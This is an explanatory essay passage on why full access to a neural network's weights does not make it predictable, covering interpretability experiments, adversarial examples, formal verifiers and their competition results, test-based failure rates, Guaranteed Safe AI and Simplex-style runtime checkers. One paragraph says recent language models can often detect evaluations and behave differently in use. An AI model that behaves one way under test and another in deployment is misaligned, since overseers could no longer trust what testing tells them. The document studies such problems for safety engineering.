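*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested predictiveness directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its price and colour. Each copy learned a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts.

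An AI system then saw ten of a copy's decisions, wrote down its best guess at the rule, and used the guess to predict 90 more. Ten examples often aren't enough to determine the rule. For example, a rule that uses four facts has 16 separate outcomes, and ten examples can show at most ten of them. In some trials the AI system also received the output of one interpretability tool, run on the same ten examples.

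Zhong and colleagues had trained some copies to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. With truthful copies, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any tool. With the others, the best tools were those that measure how strongly a small change in each fact would affect the decision. They raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, or about three to five more correct predictions out of 90. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, not which ones mattered.

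The test may understate how useful the tools are, because they could examine only ten examples and the AI system may have made poor use of their output. But a rule about four facts is far simpler than most of what a language model does, and Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that do poorly on it are unlikely to work on harder cases. The experiment does show that looking inside a network can improve predictions, though so far only a little.

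### Could anyone reverse-engineer a whole network?

Some researchers doubt that neural networks can be fully reverse-engineered. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had moved away from that goal towards narrower, practical ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the task is difficult. An explanation has to match what the network computes, be simple enough for people to inspect, and work on inputs beyond the ones used to find it. These aims conflict, because an accurate explanation can be too large to understand, while a short one may leave out parts that matter only on rare inputs. Latent software defects also tend to survive on rare inputs, so a simplified explanation could be least reliable for the inputs where people most need it.

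Other researchers hope that AI systems will do the reading, which would remove the limit on human hours. AI has already done much of the work on proofs such as the one for the xv6 kernel. Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. Zhong and colleagues had an automated system look for better tools, and it found only modest improvements in 78 experiments over about 25 hours. That attempt was brief, so it is weak evidence of what a large one could achieve.

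A computer could check every step of the xv6 proof, but no such checker exists for a statement about a neural network like "this feature represents deception". People can test the statement with interventions and predictions, but only on the inputs they choose.

### Parnas's test applied to networks

Parnas thought limited testing could be enough for systems that are continuous or built from many copies of a few small parts. Neural networks, which he was not writing about, seem at first to fit both descriptions.

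A network's calculations are mostly multiplications, additions and simple functions without sudden jumps, so a small enough change in its numerical inputs changes its scores only slightly. But the input change may have to be very small for this to hold. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network err. An altered photograph may look unchanged to a person while the network labels it as something else. Olah notes that researchers discovered adversarial examples by optimising inputs, which means repeatedly adjusting them towards a chosen result.

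Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1 (224 × 224 points in three colours), and a network's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of them. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker moves each number by 0.004, about one step of brightness out of 256, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and it rises by:

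150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

In a typical classifier, that multiplies the odds of "dog" by about 400. If the same tiny changes went up or down at random, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

A tester who added random noise would hardly see the score move and might conclude that the network was stable. Real networks have many layers, so their scores aren't simple weighted sums, but small changes to many inputs can add up in a similar way. This can't happen in a spring scale, which has only one input. Reading the weights helps an attacker too, because they show whether to raise or lower each input. Researchers can sometimes prove a limit on how far these small changes can move a network's scores.

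The last step, choosing the output, is discontinuous. A classifier reports the label with the highest score, and a language model at temperature zero picks the highest-scoring token, so when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can reverse the choice. The rounding differences that turned "Queens, New York" into "New York City" were far smaller than any change a user could make by editing the prompt.

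In many image networks, each neuron has copies that apply the same weights to different parts of the picture, so what researchers learn about one copy holds for the rest. Olah estimates that this often reduces the number of different neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. InceptionV1 has about 1,000 different neurons in those layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in the corresponding part of the human brain, so a patient team could study every one.

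Most language models likewise use the same weights at every position in a text. But their layers usually have the same design and different weights, so testing one layer reveals little about what the next one does. Similarly, engineers completely understand the single type of transistor in the 6502 processor, but this knowledge explains little of what the chip does, because that depends on how its 3,510 transistors are connected.

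Features that recur across different networks may help researchers more than exact reruns do. Olah says in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that differently built image networks often learn the same features and connect them in the same way. Studying one network could then help researchers understand the next, although they would still have to check that the familiar parts do the same job there.

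## Does software's record carry over to neural networks?

Engineers can read every weight in a neural network and, with some care, repeat every run. It is tempting to conclude that they will therefore be able to predict what it does. Software's record bears on that conclusion in three steps:

1. Engineers can read every line of a program and, if they record its hidden inputs, repeat any run exactly.
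2. Large programs still fail in ways that those engineers did not predict.
3. So the ability to read a system and repeat its runs is not enough to make it predictable.

The third step follows because one exception disproves a general rule, and software provides many exceptions to the rule that full access makes a system predictable. This step holds even if networks don't resemble programs. Anyone who expects access to make networks predictable has to name another property that networks have and large programs lack.

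The argument does not show that networks are less predictable than software. People can predict some systems of both kinds from their text alone, such as Hoare's division loop and the two-neuron network that computes the difference between two numbers. Access also made most of the repairs in this history possible. But the software that became reliable had other things besides access, and whether networks have them too is a separate question.

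### What reliable software had besides access

| What reliable software had | Where it helped | What neural networks have |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The seL4 proof compared the kernel with a precise statement of what it should do | Precise statements of a few narrow properties, but none for a task like "give good advice" |
| Separable modules | Engineers could check a small part alone and rely on the result | Some neurons and features with recognisable jobs, but no boundaries that training has to respect |
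| Enforced rules | Rust's compiler rejects code that could misuse memory | Fixed arithmetic, but usually nothing that rejects weights because they would give a bad answer |
| Known conditions of use | Curiosity's landing software had to control one planned sequence | Known conditions in some jobs, but a public chatbot receives whatever people type |

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University who researched formal methods for 20 years, thinks these gaps make current networks unsuitable for serious use. Boiten's *Does current AI represent a dead end* (2024), published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, starts with compositionality. A system is compositional if people can understand the whole from what its parts do and how they fit together. Boiten argues that large networks are close to the opposite. Each neuron follows an exact formula, but the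 formulas and wiring explain little about the network's overall behaviour.

Engineers cannot verify a neural network part by part, so they have to test it as a whole, and it has too many possible inputs to try them all. They also have no useful measure of test coverage. Under aviation's DO-178C standard, engineers measure the share of the code that their tests run, but a single test of an ordinary network already runs nearly all of it. Repairs are also difficult, because retraining a network to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. Boiten concludes that responsible professionals should avoid current AI in any serious application, and calls AI safety "an intellectually dishonest enterprise" if all its techniques rely on testing.

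Earlier in 2024, by contrast, *tl;dr* used the word "overrated" for the fear that AI systems are so different from ordinary software that software engineering has become irrelevant to them.

Boiten overstates some of the difficulties. Networks have some meaningful internal structure, as researchers showed when they changed particular features and the output changed as expected. Developers can repeat every old test on a retrained network, although Boiten says that such regression testing is impossible. But they have no reason to think that the network's untested behaviour stayed the same. Random variation in a network's answers is partly an engineering problem, and batch-invariant routines fix much of it. Boiten admits that formal methods have struggled with resource use and security in ordinary software, so the difference between networks and programs is one of degree.

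Boiten expected that more data and effort would bring "no foundational increase in reliability". AI systems have since written proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of properties of a whole operating-system kernel, which people can rely on because a separate program checked every step. These proofs fit an exception Boiten allowed for AI that is combined with theorem proving or used where a larger system can detect its errors. The rest of the argument is strongest where nobody can check the AI's answer.

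### Would more money or better readers be enough?

Halpern blamed bad software on customers who won't pay for better, and the Space Shuttle group's low error rate supports him. Even if budgets explain software's failures, those failures are still evidence of the limits of access, because cheap and expensive projects can read their own code equally well. The Shuttle group spent its money on things beyond access: detailed specifications, independent testers and long reviews. It is unclear what the developers of a chatbot should buy. They can pay for more tests, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent of the Shuttle's 2,500-page specification for helpful conversation.

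A more serious objection is that better readers could perhaps find defects in weights, just as AI systems found many old software defects in 2026. Code is easier to judge, though, because a crash or a write outside a program's own memory is a defect whatever the program is for, and an AI system can confirm it by running the program. A strange pattern in a network's weights, by contrast, might be harmful, harmless or useful.

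People can still test AIs that read weights by checking their predictions. Suppose an AI examines a medical chatbot's weights and predicts that the chatbot will recommend double the correct dose whenever a question gives the patient's weight in pounds. People can test this by asking the chatbot a few hundred such questions. If AI readers make many surprising, correct predictions, networks will have become more predictable. Interpretability tools have so far improved predictions only slightly in controlled tests, but the tools may improve quickly. Even then, people would need a way to judge what the AI readers had missed, which is still difficult for code.

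### What verifiers can prove about a network

Computer scientists have built programs, called verifiers, that prove facts about neural networks. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs, and a property that the output should have. It tries either to prove that every input in the range gives an output with that property or to find a counterexample.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works. It computes *h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*), and adds them. Suppose *a* and *b* can each be anything from 0 to 1, and somebody wants a proof that the output never exceeds 1.5. The cheapest method follows the range of each value through the network:

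1. *a* − *b* is between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. *b* − *a* is also between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. The output is therefore between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The two neurons are never positive at the same time, and the calculation lost that fact, just as a simple analyser of ordinary code forgets that two variables are equal. The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem:

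- If *a* is at least *b*, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
- If *a* is less than *b*, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1.

Both cases are below 1.5, which completes the proof. It covers infinitely many pairs of numbers.

Every neuron of this type can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by tracking how each neuron depends on the original inputs. Simple ranges get worse with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them for some intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four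 layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on networks with between about 100 and 138 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

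The top of that size range is a little misleading. The network with 138 million weights appeared in only 18 problems, and some of those let only a few points of an image vary. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are especially difficult to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers of one group of transformer problems deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow. The larger of the two networks has about 76,000 weights. The language model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman has 235 billion, about three million times as many. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports that verification of large language models still relies mainly on probing and testing.

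### What the proofs leave out

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. The verifier has to prove that a network gives a particular photograph the same label even if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but all of them are close to one that somebody has already labelled. It does not define what a dog, for example, looks like in general, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

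People can write broader specifications when a network has only a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. One set of problems uses small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state what the advice should be across a range of situations. Another set uses controllers with two to six inputs, and its specifications cover every state within fixed limits. These networks have a specification and known conditions of use, which is much of what reliable software had.

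Correct behaviour is harder to specify for language. Almost a third of the problems in the 2026 contest involve two small networks that classify sentences. One of them helps to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. The people who set the problems collected rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A proof shows that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly, but it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or new wordings that fall outside the box. The bugs in the verified system Verdi were in a similar place, where unverified code passed data to the verified part.

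Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, the fourth-place tool made 94, and the last-place tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch these errors. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no wrong verdicts, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

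Rounding also causes trouble, as it does when servers run language models. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the networks round their results. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a rule on one type of hardware and satisfy it on another. The organisers now check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues point out that this makes the judging repeatable but doesn't show how a borderline network will behave on a different machine.

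### Do networks degrade gradually?

Small changes usually affect a network's scores only slightly, whereas an off-by-one error can break a binary search completely. Networks might therefore show signs of trouble before they fail badly, which would make testing more informative for them than for programs.

The competition's data allow a direct check. One group of problems uses six image networks that a researcher trained to withstand small changes to an image. Before the contest, the researcher ran a verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table gives the results for three of the networks. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the limit on changes applies to every colour value in the image.

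| Images and largest permitted change | Correct on the original image | Proved correct for every permitted change | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the network classified 17.5% of the images correctly, but there was no proof for them. At most 6.6 points of that are unsettled cases. For the rest, at least 10.9% of the images, a change of less than 1% in brightness gives a wrong label, even though the researcher had trained the network to resist exactly this. In the second row, training the network to resist larger changes gave more protection, but it classified far fewer of the original images correctly.

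These are worst cases. The objection may be correct about random noise, since random changes mostly cancel out, but it is wrong about changes that somebody has chosen. It also matters less when a network's output is an action. If an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, the damage does not depend on how narrowly that command outscored the right one. Some programs also fail gently, like the telephone exchanges that lost a little data without anyone noticing.

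### When a low failure rate is enough

Many jobs don't need perfection. A program that sorts holiday photographs can make mistakes, and Boiten exempts weather forecasting because people have always expected probabilities from it. For these jobs, developers can skip proof and measure how often the network fails. If they try 30,000 randomly chosen requests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. This method works as well for a network as for any other system, and it doesn't require looking inside.

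However, the tests have to resemble actual use. A short calculation shows how much protection is lost if they don't. Suppose no type of request is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the tests. Each type then causes at most *k* times as many of the failures in use as it did in testing, so for the total:

failure rate in use ≤ *k* × failure rate in tests

If *k* is 50, the limit of one in 10,000 becomes one in 200. If users send a type of request that the tests never included, no value of *k* is large enough, so the tests place no limit on the failures it causes. A public chatbot can easily receive such requests, because people bring up new subjects and copy tricks from each other. An attacker who finds one prompt that causes a failure can send it thousands of times.

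Recent language models can often detect evaluations, so a model could behave well in every test and differently in use. In the formula, real requests would then count as a type that never appeared in the tests, even if they covered the same subjects. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling a model's answers to real users. This gives a fair sample of past use, but any failures it finds have already reached users. Retraining also produces a new network, so the count of failure-free tests has to restart.

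### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe instead of inferring it from tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what people are uncertain about.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
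- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues would make developers responsible for supplying such evidence once a system passes some level of risk or capability. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The proof would show that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit for any sequence the machine accepts.

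*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, considers an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's main objection is that a proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, scientists might have to simulate a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a good model, scientists would need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Customers would also have no easy way to tell whether their machine was the one the proof described. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also calls the DNA proposal far beyond the state of the art, since biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does.

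Dickson described the approach as aiming for a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair, because the specification can set a permitted probability of harm. This is a good correction, and the DNA example does use a limit on risk. But the calculated probability still comes from the world model. If the model leaves out one way a virus can spread, that probability will be too low, however carefully somebody checks the proof.

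A world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. Astrée's ranges for the Airbus software were sometimes too wide but never too narrow. In a comment on the defence, a critic asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. It would be hard because a model wide enough to include every possible human reaction would probably include a harmful reaction to almost any sentence, so a chatbot could pass only by saying nothing.

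Progress since 2024 has been uneven. AI has made proofs far easier to write, which helps with the verifier. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help there, but doubted that it would soon do as much for the world model or the specification. The xv6 kernel fits that expectation. AI made its proof much quicker to write, but the proof relied on an existing official model of the processor, and people still had to decide what the kernel should guarantee. A processor is also much simpler than a human body, and its designers wrote down how it should work. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not see that as a substitute for work on AI safety.

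Another comment on the defence dismissed the idea that researchers could verify significant safety properties, but called monitoring AI systems while they run "an excellent idea". Control engineers have a well-tested way to do that.

### Checked limits around an unverified part

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex design, which lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. It has three parts:

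1. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. This could be a neural network.
2. A simple controller does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
3. A small checker, which they have also verified, watches the system. It switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

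Suppose a network controls a car's speed. Ten times a second, a checker measures the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle ahead. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It can speed up by at most 2 metres per second every second, and its brakes can slow it by 6. The worst the network can do before the next check is to accelerate for a tenth of a second:

- In that time the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second.
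- To stop from that speed, it needs 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.0 metres.

If the road is clear for more than about 36 metres, the checker can safely leave the network in charge until the next measurement. Otherwise it applies the brakes. The car will stop in time whatever the network does. Engineers can rely on this without reading the network's weights, and they can replace the network without repeating the proof.

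The guarantee depends on the figures being right. On an icy road where the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the car would need about 104 metres to stop, and a checker set for dry roads would act far too late. The distance sensor also has to work, and if the car uses a second neural network to spot obstacles in camera images, the guarantee is only as reliable as that network.

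A simple checker is possible only under certain conditions:

- People can define the danger in terms of something the system can measure reliably.
- The checker can detect the danger while there is still time to act.
- There is a fallback that is safe from every state in which the checker might use it. The fallback in Leveson's chemical reactor, which was to leave all the controls as they were, did not meet this condition.
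- The checker is much simpler than the part it guards, so that engineers can verify it.

Some uses of AI meet these conditions. A proof assistant rejects a faulty proof no matter how an AI system produced it, apart from rare bugs in the checker. A bank can let an AI agent make payments and have an ordinary program block any above a fixed amount. This stops a large theft in a single payment, but many small payments could still add up unless the program also limits the total.

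Medical advice is much harder to check this way. No small program can tell whether an answer will mislead a particular patient, and a doctor may not be available to review the answer first. Refusing to answer isn't always a safe fallback, because someone asking about chest pain might then wait instead of calling an ambulance.
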